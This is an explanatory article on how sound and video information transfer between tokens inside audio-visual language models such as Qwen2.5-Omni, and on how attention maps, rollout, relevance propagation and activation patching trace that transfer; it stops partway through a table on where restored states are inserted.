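# How audio and visual information mix inside multimodal transformers, and how the transfer is traced

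## How sound and video share one transformer

An audio-visual language model takes in sound, video and text and answers in text. A user can give it a ten-second clip and ask what sport the people in it are playing, or ask for a caption. Sometimes the picture is enough to answer correctly, and sometimes the answer depends on the sound. *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tennis match that can be identified by a visible racket, while the sound of the impacts would fit several sports. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined street with a blue car and a woman walking a dog, where the only sound is the siren of an ambulance out of view.

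In most recent designs, the model combines sound and video inside its language model. The language model is a transformer, a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Each vector represents one token, which can be a piece of text, a patch of video or a short stretch of sound. In these layers, tokens of one modality can pick up information from tokens of another, which is called cross-modal transfer. Research on how this works is new, and Selvakumar and colleagues describe their April 2026 paper as the first study of the internal mechanisms of such models.

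### From clip to token sequence

Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, has the usual layout. Both of the groups just named ran experiments on it. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) divides the system into a Thinker, the language model that generates text, and a Talker, which produces speech from the Thinker's output. Cross-modal transfer happens in the Thinker.

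Sound and video first go through separate encoders. The system resamples the soundtrack to 16 kHz and turns it into a spectrogram with 128 frequency channels, from which an audio encoder makes roughly one vector for every 40 milliseconds. This encoder processes sound in two-second blocks, so an audio vector may also reflect neighbouring sounds from its own block. A vision encoder of about 675 million parameters cuts each frame into patches 14 pixels wide, and a small network merges every two-by-two group of patches into one vector. Learned projections then map both encoders' outputs into the vector space that the language model uses for words. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) examines a version in which that space has 3,584 dimensions.

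Neither encoder receives the other's input, so when the tokens enter the language model, each video token holds only visual information and each audio token holds only audio information. Any audio information found later in a video token must have been transferred there inside the language model.

Next comes the ordering. Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the clip into windows of two seconds, and within each window it places all the video tokens first and all the audio tokens after them. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, write out the whole input, with a system prompt at the front and the question at the end:

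system prompt, V₁, A₁, V₂, A₂, …, V_C, A_C, question

Here V₁ stands for all the video tokens in the first window, A₁ for all its audio tokens, and C for the number of windows. At 40 milliseconds per token, a full window holds about 50 audio tokens. In their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version, Jung and colleagues list 1,440 video tokens and 249 audio tokens, or nearly six video tokens for each audio token. The audio tokens cover just under ten seconds of sound.

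Every token also carries a position code. For audio and video, the code includes the time in steps of 40 milliseconds, so a frame and a sound from the same moment get matching times. For video, it also includes the token's vertical and horizontal position. These codes affect how strongly tokens match one another, but they don't change the order of the sequence, which determines which other tokens each token can attend to.

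### What happens inside a layer

The vector that represents one token at one layer is its hidden state. A layer changes it in two steps, both of them additions:

hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l)

The hidden state of token i after layer l is the sum of its state after the previous layer, the output a of an attention block, and the output f of a feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays unless a later block cancels it.

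The attention block consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j determine how much token i reads from token j. The value of token j is the content that moves. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

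A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

output = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Row i of the matrix A holds the attention weights of token i, one for each token it might read from. Softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides them by their sum, so the weights in every row are positive or zero and add up to one. A further learned matrix maps the head's output back into the residual stream.

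M is the causal mask. Its entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 when token j is token i or comes before it, and minus infinity when token j comes later. Softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, uses this mask to keep the decoder from using later positions. Without it, a model learning to predict the next token could copy that token from its input.

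Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the feed-forward block as multiplying the state at one position by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function, multiplying by a second matrix and adding the result at the same position. Normalisation rescales each vector using only that vector's statistics. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final state at one position into logits, the scores for each candidate next token, and softmax converts these into probabilities.

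Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Adding feed-forward blocks would not change this, because they also process each token separately. An audio-visual model without attention would therefore predict its answer from the last input token alone, and would give the same answer whatever clip came before it.

### What the token order permits

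Since attention is the only way across, and the mask allows reading only backwards, the order of the tokens fixes the possible directions of transfer. For window number c in Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Reading token | Video within reach | Audio within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Video in window c | windows 1 to c | windows 1 to c−1 |
| Audio in window c | windows 1 to c | windows 1 to c |
| Question text | all windows | all windows |

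(Within its own block of video or audio, a token reaches only itself and the tokens before it.)

Audio tokens can attend to video tokens in the same window, but only video tokens in later windows can attend to that audio. The mask depends on a token's position in the sequence, regardless of when the sound or frame occurred. For example, an audio token from the first tenth of a second can attend to a frame from 1.9 seconds, because the frame comes earlier in the sequence. The token for that frame can't attend to the audio token, although the sound happened first.

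The video tokens of the first window can never hold audio information. At every layer they can attend only to the system prompt and to one another, and because none of these tokens starts with audio information, none can gain it at a later layer. No video token can attend to the audio of the final window. A clip of two seconds or less has only one window, so no information can pass from its audio to its video tokens.

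A ten-second clip has five windows. Of the 25 ways to pair one window's video with one window's audio, 15 let the audio attend to the video and 10 let the video attend to the audio. The imbalance is milder than in the first window alone, where the video comes before any audio and so cannot attend to it. If the video tokens are spread evenly over the clip, a fifth of them are in that first window, and an experiment that searches those tokens for audio information will find none.

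Because the question comes after the clip, the hidden states of the audio and video tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so the mixing of sound and picture cannot adapt to the question. The question can still change how later text tokens use the result. Similarly, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* that the states of all tokens before the first audio or video token, including those of the system prompt, do not depend on what follows. To test whether text can influence the representation of a video, a researcher has to put the text before the video, as *From Vision to Language* (2026) did for its text-to-vision experiments.

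The layout varies between models. According to *Towards Omnimodal Expressions and Reasoning in Referring Audio-Visual Segmentation* (2025), VideoLLaMA, an earlier system, places all the video tokens before all the audio tokens. With a causal mask, audio tokens can then attend to the whole video, but video tokens can't attend to any audio. The same paper describes video-SALMONN as joining audio and visual features into single vectors before the language model, so there are no separate video tokens to receive audio information. Qwen's later models also changed the layout. Qwen3-Omni drops the fixed two-second windows and aligns audio and video by absolute time (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), and Qwen3.5-Omni puts a written timestamp before each stretch of video (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). Findings about the direction of transfer are therefore specific to the token order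 of the model tested.

### One attention step on three tokens

The shortest sequence in which sound can reach video is v1 and a1 from the first window, followed by v2 from the second. In this example, each token has a hidden state of two numbers, the first for picture content and the second for sound content. Both video tokens start at (1, 0) and the audio token at (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, each token's value equals its hidden state, and the head's output is added to the residual stream unchanged.

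Suppose the attention weights are these:

| Token | Weight on v1 | Weight on a1 | Weight on v2 | Attention output | Hidden state after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| a1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 1.6) |
| v2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.6) |

The mask sets three of the weights to zero, and the match between queries and keys determines the rest. For v2 to put three times as much weight on a1 as on either video token, its score for a1 must be higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

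The output for v2 is 0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 0.6), so v2 started with no sound content and now has 0.6. The first video token, v1, has no sound content and never gains any, because its row of weights stays (1, 0, 0) in every layer. The audio token, a1, has picked up 0.4 of picture content from v1. From the next layer on, any token that attends to a1 also takes in a little of the picture. Attention rollout is an attempt to track this indirect transfer by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

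Elhage and colleagues stress that different matrices determine where a head reads and what it copies from there, so a weight of 0.6 does not mean that 60 per cent of the useful information has moved. If the value of a1 were (0, 0.1), v2 would still give it a weight of 0.6 but would receive only 0.06 of sound.

Real models contain tokens much like this, called sink tokens, which draw a very large share of attention from other tokens, more or less regardless of what they represent. In text models, a sink token is often the first token or a punctuation mark, and in vision models it is often a patch of background. The usual explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights in each row add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

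Researchers disagree about what else sinks do. Some think sinks absorb attention that a head doesn't need, so a head that attends mostly to them is close to idle. Others think sinks gather general information about the input. Yoo and colleagues found that the values of sink tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni are small, as the first view predicts, but the results of removing attention heads one at a time fit that view poorly. Two heads gave the sink almost the same attention (scores of 0.76 and 0.78), yet removing one improved the overall result on a benchmark of audio-visual hallucinations by 1.36 per cent, while removing the other worsened it by 3.91 per cent. Heavy attention to a sink therefore doesn't prove that a head is useless, and sound and visual information might still mix in sinks. Researchers also disagree about how to decide which tokens count as sinks.

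### Three questions about the transfer

If a1 carries the siren and the model predicts its answer from a last token placed after v2, a researcher can ask where information from the sound sits after it has moved, which routes the answer needs, and which positions supply the output. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

In the example, v2's hidden state contains some information about the siren. To locate such information, Jung and colleagues damage one modality's input, then copy in the hidden states of the other modality's tokens from an intact run. If the original answer becomes more likely again, the copied states must have contained information from the damaged modality.

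But even if v2 contains information about the siren, the answer may not depend on it. The last token can attend to a1 directly, and if it does, blocking v2's attention to a1 might change nothing. Suharitdamrong and colleagues use attention knockout to test which routes the answer depends on. They set chosen entries of the attention mask to minus infinity in a band of layers and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls.

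If the last token instead takes most of its siren content from v2, tracing the word "siren" to the positions that supplied it will lead to a video position, although the information came from the soundtrack. Cascone and colleagues split the logit of each generated word into contributions from the positions that attention reads. They warn that their method assigns each contribution to the position where it was read, and that interleaved audio and video positions may carry information from the other modality.

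## What attention maps show and where they mislead

A model computes its attention weights on every run, so they are the easiest evidence to collect about how sound and video mix. For one token in one layer, the weights on all the audio tokens add up to audio's share of that token's attention. In the three-token example, v2's attention is 0.6 on audio and 0.4 on video. Researchers average these shares over heads, tokens and clips, and plot the result layer by layer.

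### Attention shares by layer

Selvakumar and colleagues measured these shares in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 36 layers, as it captioned 500 clips, half of them with a soundtrack from a different clip. They recorded where the tokens of the generated caption attended. In layers 0 to 5, 40 to 50 per cent of attention went to audio. Audio's share then fell to nearly zero, while video's rose to 20 to 40 per cent in layers 15 to 30. The text of the user's request received the largest share in every layer, 60 to 100 per cent, although it has the fewest tokens. (These ranges must be approximate, since audio can't receive 50 per cent and the request 60 per cent in the same layer.) The team concluded that the model attends to audio in early layers and largely ignores it in later ones.

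Work on token compression seems to contradict this. Compression methods delete some audio and video tokens to make a model faster, and many use attention to decide which to keep. *OmniZip* (2025) reports that audio tokens get more attention than video tokens across the layers, and that attention to both falls with depth. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation Before Ranking*, found that audio got more attention in all 28 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, even when the question was about the picture.

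The studies disagree partly because they count attention differently. Guo and colleagues describe attention per token, while the captioning figures are totals for each modality. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, video tokens outnumbered audio tokens by nearly six to one. At that ratio, if video received 30 per cent of the attention and audio 10 per cent, each audio token would get nearly twice as much as each video token. Guo and colleagues also measured attention from the question's tokens, whereas Selvakumar and colleagues measured it from the caption's.

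Guo and colleagues traced the advantage to the keys. The key of any audio token is the average audio key plus that token's own deviation from it, so its score against a query q has two parts:

q · k = q · (average audio key) + q · (deviation)

The first part is the same for every audio token, relevant or not. In layer 3, the queries at all 645 positions they examined for questions about the picture pointed closer to the average audio key than to the average video key. Audio's advantage nearly disappeared when they replaced the soundtrack with silence or white noise, and a real soundtrack from another clip gave an intermediate result. The model was evidently responding to the sound, but it didn't necessarily need it. When they compressed the input, accuracy was 3.1 points higher with audio as 10 per cent of the remaining tokens than with 70 per cent.

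Attention also varies with position in the clip. *Omni-modal Compression can be Surprisingly Simple* (2026) divides clips into time windows and looks at the 20 per cent of windows that receive the most attention. If attention were even, these windows would get 20 per cent of it. In the first layer, they got 27 to 29 per cent of the attention to video and 43 to 46 per cent of the attention to audio, and the concentration grew in deeper layers. Sinks appeared mainly near the start of the video and the end of the audio.

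A token's share of attention also depends on how many other tokens there are. *OmniScope* (2026) shows that tokens in layer 3 of the 3-billion-parameter model attend mostly to their neighbours. After tokens were randomly deleted, attention between distant windows and between modalities became much stronger. The weights in each row add up to one, so deleting a token's neighbours shifts its attention to the remaining tokens, which alone can increase cross-modal attention.

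### Attention rollout

By the middle of the network, video tokens may already contain audio information, and audio tokens some visual information. An attention share computed in layer 15 therefore measures how much attention goes to each set of positions, without separating the audio and visual information they hold by then. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original input tokens.

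They start from the residual stream. If a layer adds the attention output to the existing states, and if the values are simply those states, then the new states are (W + I) times the old ones. W is the attention matrix, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for what each token keeps of itself. Halving the sum makes each row add up to one again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices across layers, with the latest layer on the left:

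R = A(l) × A(l−1) × … × A(1)

The entry of R in row i and column j estimates how much of token i, after layer l, comes from input token j. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each route between the two tokens and adds the results.

Suppose the three-token model has two layers with the same attention weights as before. Rollout gives these shares:

| Token | After one layer: v1 | a1 | v2 | After two layers: v1 | a1 | v2 |
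|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| v2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Audio's share of v2 rises from 0.30 to 0.42 in the second layer. Of that 0.42, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 is audio that v2 picked up in the first layer and kept. The other 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 comes from a1, which is still 80 per cent audio at that point. Audio's share of v1 stays at zero.

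In this example, rollout is exactly right. Working through the second layer by hand gives v2 a hidden state of (2.32, 1.68), which is 42 per cent sound. The match depends on the example leaving out the value transformations and feed-forward blocks that real models have. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

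Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer text model that they trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out the input words one at a time, ranked the words by how much each removal changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared this ranking with the rankings from attention. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout hardly helped on a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where they measured importance with gradients. The correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

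Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that with such a mask, rollout would favour the first tokens of the sequence, and they advised correcting for the number of tokens that each token can attend to. The three-token example shows how strong this effect can be. With the same weights in every layer, audio's share of v2 peaks at 44 per cent after three layers and then declines. v1 accounts for 93 per cent of v2 after 14 layers and more than 99 per cent after 28. This is due to v1's position rather than its content. As the first token, v1 can attend only to itself, so it keeps its whole share, while every later token passes some of its share to earlier tokens at each layer.

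*FastAV* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two audio-visual language models, VideoLLaMA2 and video-SALMONN 2. In VideoLLaMA2, rollout was fairly even in layer 4, but by layer 14 of 28 it had concentrated on the earliest tokens and stayed there. The raw attention weights had no such clear pattern. *FastAV* interprets the concentration as a sign that the early tokens carry the most essential information. The pattern is weak evidence for this, because the causal mask would push rollout toward the early tokens whatever they contained.

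*AtMan* (2023) describes another distortion in a causal model that takes in images and text. The model's rollout maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly also because of the mask. In a test of locating objects in photographs, rollout reached an average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for a method that changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output.

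### What the weights leave out

Both shares and rollout use only the weights, not the values. If a1 had the small value (0, 0.1), v2 would be only about 4 per cent sound after one layer, but rollout would still give 30 per cent.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT, a text model. For each pair of tokens, they passed the value vector through the head's output matrix, multiplied the result by the attention weight and measured its length. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator tokens that mark the ends of passages, but by this measure the separators contributed little. The larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its value vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), while ordinary words showed almost no such relation (−0.06). In a German-to-English translation model,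 the lengths also showed more accurately than the weights which German word each English word translated.

A short vector can still matter. Yoo and colleagues set the largest dimension of the sink's key to zero in Qwen2.5-Omni, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent on one audio-visual question set and from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent on another. The change should have been harmless if the sink were only a place to put spare attention. Their explanation is that almost every token attends strongly to the sink, so its small value works like a constant added to every token. However, the change also shifts a lot of attention onto other tokens, which alone could have lowered accuracy.

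### Relevance propagation for two modalities

A different way to bring in the values is to ask how each attention weight affects the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, did this for models that combine images and text. They pick one output, such as the answer "yes", and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that weight rose slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

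Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Since a head's output is the weighted sum of the values, the gradient for the weight on token j depends on the value of token j. The gradient is large when that value pushes the output towards the chosen answer, and small when the value is tiny or pushes in an irrelevant direction.

Some of these models keep the two modalities in separate streams, which read from each other through cross-attention. For streams s and q, the method maintains four maps. The two within-modality maps, R(ss) and R(qq), start as identity matrices, because each token initially contains only itself. The cross-modality maps, R(sq) and R(qs), start at zero. When the tokens of s attend to one another, two maps change:

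R(ss) ← R(ss) + Ā R(ss)

R(sq) ← R(sq) + Ā R(sq)

The second rule is needed because a token of s may already contain material from q, which it now passes on to other tokens of s. When s attends to q directly, the rules are:

R(sq) ← R(sq) + R̄(ss)ᵀ Ā R̄(qq)

R(ss) ← R(ss) + Ā R(qs)

The bars mark a normalisation that gives equal weight to a token's original information and the information added to it since. The last rule accounts for information that moved from s to q earlier and is now returning to s.

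An audio-visual language model with a single sequence has no separate streams, so Chefer and colleagues keep one joint map and use only the first rule. The audio columns in the last token's row then show how relevant the audio is to the answer.

Suppose the three-token model has one layer and predicts its answer from v2. If raising v2's weight on a1 increases the answer's score at a rate of 0.5, the relevance of a1 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the answer doesn't depend on the sound, the relevance is zero, although the attention weight is still 0.6. The relevance is also zero if the sound lowers the answer's score, because the method discards negative products. This is a drawback for clips in which sound and picture disagree.

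Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on models that did not process sound. For 10,000 questions about images, they removed input tokens in order of relevance. In LXMERT, a model with separate streams, accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80 per cent of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. They also used the maps to outline objects that a detection model had found, with an average precision of 13.1, against 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. The advantage over rollout was much smaller for an image classifier with a single sequence. When they removed the least relevant tokens first, the area under the accuracy curve was 54.6 for their method and 53.1 for rollout (higher is better).

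### The spike at layer 31

Suharitdamrong and colleagues examined the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, as the captioning study did, but they gave it multiple-choice questions and tracked the attention of the last token. For most of the network, this token attended mainly to the system prompt and the question, and its attention to audio and video faded with depth. At layer 31, its attention to video jumped, and it stayed high through layer 35, the final layer. A natural interpretation would be that the model draws on the video again just before it answers.

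The attention maps suggested instead that the spike came from a small number of video tokens, generally the first token of a frame. Their hidden states were much longer vectors than those of other tokens, with extreme values in dimensions 318, 1819 and 1874. A sink token in the system prompt had extreme values in the same three dimensions. That sink was present by layer 15, but the video sinks were still absent at layer 30.

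Calling these tokens sinks doesn't show that attention to them is useless, and the label can be unreliable. One common test labels a token a sink if it has large values in a fixed set of dimensions. When Yoo and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5-Omni, it labelled most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks, including tokens that covered a helicopter in a clip where the question was about the helicopter. A stricter test, which requires a value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median, typically found one sink per layer.

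Suharitdamrong and colleagues therefore blocked the attention and checked the answers on AV-SpeakerBench, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about who says what and when in a video.

| Attention blocked from layer 31 onwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| From the last token to video | 42.24% |
| From all text tokens to video | 42.31% |
| From all text tokens to video and audio | 42.52% |

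Blocking the attention behind the spike did not reduce accuracy. For these questions, the model did not need to read from the clip in its last five layers, however large the weights were. Any clip information used in the answer must already have been in the text tokens by then, but the experiment does not show how it got there. Overall accuracy is also a coarse measure, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

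Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that attention to sinks may also explain why sound and picture appear to combine so late in captioning. But the layer-31 sinks can't explain the whole captioning curve, because video's share was 20 to 40 per cent in layers 15 to 30 of the same model, before these sinks appear.

### What attention maps are still good for

Exact zeros are the most reliable entries in an attention map. If rollout gives exactly zero for two tokens, no path through the layers connects them, as with the sound and the first window of video.

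Attention can also help rank tokens within one modality. Guo and colleagues first set separate numbers of audio and video tokens to keep, then used attention to choose among the tokens in each modality. With a quarter of the tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model kept 98.7 per cent of its original performance. On another model, OmniVinci-9B, the method beat a single ranking of all tokens by up to 12.9 points. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) uses an adjusted form of rollout to locate, within the picture, the object that a question refers to.

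Comparing a model's maps under two conditions is safer than interpreting a single map, because a bias towards certain positions should affect both maps in much the same way. *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Choi et al., 2026) applied rollout to a speech recogniser that also uses video of the speaker's lips. As noise in the sound increased, the influence between the two streams became more lopsided, with the audio representations drawing more on the video.

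Researchers can also use maps to choose which tokens to remove in an experiment. In *FastAV*, Jung, Jang and colleagues found that rollout was concentrated on early tokens, so they deleted the later ones at layer 14. VideoLLaMA2 places all its video tokens before its audio tokens, so this cut the audio from 1,496 tokens to 10. Average accuracy on AVHBench, a benchmark of audio-visual hallucinations, rose from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent, while deleting tokens at random lowered it to 69.0. The model didn't need most of its audio tokens after layer 14. Either their information had already moved to other tokens or the model had made little use of it, but the maps and the deletion don't show which.

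## How a restoration experiment isolates cross-modal transfer

Restoring hidden states from an intact run tests more directly whether information from the sound has moved into other tokens. Researchers developed this technique, called activation patching or causal tracing, on text models, and it needs an extra step to work with sound and video together.

### Causal tracing in text models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They ran it three times on each such prompt:

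1. In the clean run, the model gets the intact prompt, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one token's hidden state at one layer with the saved clean state. The later layers then run as usual.

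Two differences summarise the outcome, where P is the probability of the original answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the correct word had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.5 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring the state of the prompt's last token in the final layer always recovers the full effect, because the model computes its answer from that state, so a large effect there is expected.

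Others soon adapted the method to models that take more than text as input. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) applied the method to models that take in sound and text. Chen, Huang and Lee replaced a recording with silence, then restored the original internal states of the text tokens in a question such as "What gender is the speaker?" The question doesn't contain the answer, so if restoring a text token's state brings the answer back, that information must have come from the recording.

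### When sound and picture agree

That reasoning fails for a clip of a barking dog. If a researcher silences the soundtrack, the picture still shows the dog, so the model may well give the same answer, leaving nothing to restore. If the researcher damages both sound and picture, restoring the video tokens will probably bring the answer back, but those tokens already carried information about the dog from the picture. Neither result shows whether the video tokens had also received information from the audio.

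Jung and colleagues get around this by choosing the clips. The model answers a question about each clip with both modalities, with the sound alone and with the picture alone. Call these answers ŷ(av), ŷ(a) and ŷ(v). They keep only clips that meet one of two conditions:

audio-dominant: ŷ(av) = ŷ(a) ≠ ŷ(v)

video-dominant: ŷ(av) = ŷ(v) ≠ ŷ(a)

In an audio-dominant clip, the model gives a different answer when it has only the picture. Researchers save the hidden states from a clean run, then zero the raw audio before it reaches the audio encoder, which changes the answer. In the restored run, the audio is still zeroed, but they copy the saved states into a chosen set of video tokens. They don't restore the audio or question tokens. For a video-dominant clip, they zero the video and restore audio tokens.

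The picture is identical in all three runs, so a video token's state can differ between the clean and corrupted runs only because of information it received from audio tokens, either directly or through other tokens. In the three-token example, v2's state after the first layer was (1.4, 0.6). If silence turns a1 into (0, 0) and the attention weights stay the same, that state becomes (1.4, 0). Restoration adds back the missing 0.6 of sound and changes nothing else.

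The first video token, v1, has the same state in both runs, so restoring it has no effect. The same is true of every video token in the first window of Qwen2.5-Omni. These tokens can therefore be used to check the code, which must contain a mistake if restoring them alone changes the answer.

In a real model, silencing the audio also changes the attention weights. It changes the key of a1, and because the weights in a row add up to one, v2 will then also take a different amount from v1. The clean state of v2 may therefore contain a different mix of visual content than in the silenced run, as well as some sound. Recovery proves that the sound influenced the video token, and it is good evidence, but not quite proof, that the token holds a description of the sound.

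### Two indirect effects

Jung and colleagues measure both the return of the original answer and the retreat of the wrong one. Let S be the set of restored tokens, o(clean) the answer in the clean run and o(corrupt) the answer in the corrupted run. Then

IE_clean(S) = P(restored)[o(clean)] − P(corrupted)[o(clean)]

IE_corrupt(S) = P(corrupted)[o(corrupt)] − P(restored)[o(corrupt)]

Both are positive when restoration moves the model back towards its original behaviour.

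Take a clip of someone coughing with a hand in front of their mouth. From the picture alone, the model thinks the person is eating. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Run | Coughing | Eating | 18 other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sound zeroed | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Sound zeroed, all video tokens restored | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Sound zeroed, a few video tokens restored | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

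Restoring all the video tokens gives an IE_clean of 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09 and an IE_corrupt of 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. Restoring the small set gives an IE_clean of zero and an IE_corrupt of 0.10, because "eating" became less likely but the probability went to other wrong answers. That could happen if the copied states merely disrupted the model's computation, so a high IE_corrupt is weak evidence of transfer without a high IE_clean.

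Chen and colleagues divide the indirect effect by the total effect and call the result the recovery rate. In the example, the total effect is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, so restoring all the video tokens recovers 0.09 / 0.55, or 16 per cent. Jung and colleagues report the effects in plain percentage points. Percentage points work well for comparing sets of tokens in one model, but less well for comparing models, since zeroing the sound may lower one model's score by 55 points and another's by only 10.

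The same change in an answer's logit can also change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 1 per cent to 7 per cent, but one of 30 per cent to 76 per cent. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) therefore recommends measuring the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong answer. It also found that measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer, because that answer's probability can't fall much further if it is already near zero in the corrupted run.

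The logit difference has its own weakness. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit does not rise. In the last row of the table, it increases by 0.18 although "coughing" is no more likely. They advise computing several measures and checking whether they agree. Reporting IE_clean and IE_corrupt separately at least shows when this happens.

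### Which clips pass the filter

The clips come from the test set of VGGSound, a collection of everyday videos, each labelled with a class of sound. Jung and colleagues used earlier research on which classes models recognise mainly from sound or mainly from images to pick 20 classes for an audio set and 20 for a video set. The audio set includes coughing, sobbing, whistling and a beeping smoke detector. The video set is mostly sport, with a few others such as mouse clicking and a talking parrot. Each class has 50 clips, so each set starts with 1,000. The model chooses the best description of each clip from 20 options.

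They then applied the filter separately to each of five models:

| Model | Audio-dominant clips kept | Video-dominant clips kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 349 | 548 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (3B) | 315 | 646 |
| video-SALMONN-o1 (7B) | 184 | 828 |
| video-SALMONN2+ (7B) | 369 | 808 |
| video-SALMONN2+ (3B) | 141 | 890 |

Between 14 and 37 per cent of the audio set passed, and between 55 and 89 per cent of the video set. Each model has its own selection of clips, so a difference between two models can come from the clips as well as the models.

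The filter also limits what the results apply to. It removes clips where sound and picture lead to the same answer, as they do in most videos. It also removes clips where the joint answer differs from both single-modality answers. Some of those may require the model to combine the two, such as by matching a voice to the person whose lips are moving. In the remaining clips, one modality is enough and the other misleads the model. Information may move differently when sound and picture support each other, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

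The conditions also compare the model's answers only with one another, not with the correct label, so a clip can pass even if the joint answer is wrong. The tracing is still valid, since a wrong answer can also depend on transferred information, but the results cover both correct and incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues more strictly excluded every recording that the model got wrong in the clean run.

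### Where to put the states back

A saved state can be inserted at several points in a layer. Jung and colleagues replace the state that enters the attention block in every layer. They reason that the question can take up the restored information only through attention. If they restored a video token after the attention block, the text tokens would already have attended to the damaged version in that layer.

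A control experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni used audio-dominant clips and restored the audio tokens themselves. Those tokens carry the decisive information, so restoring them in a good place should bring back most of the original answer.

| Where the audio tokens are restored | IE_clean | IE_corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attention block | 63.72 | 35.22 |
| After the attention block | 3.01 | 2.38 |
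| After the feed-forward block | 20.96 | 11.67 |

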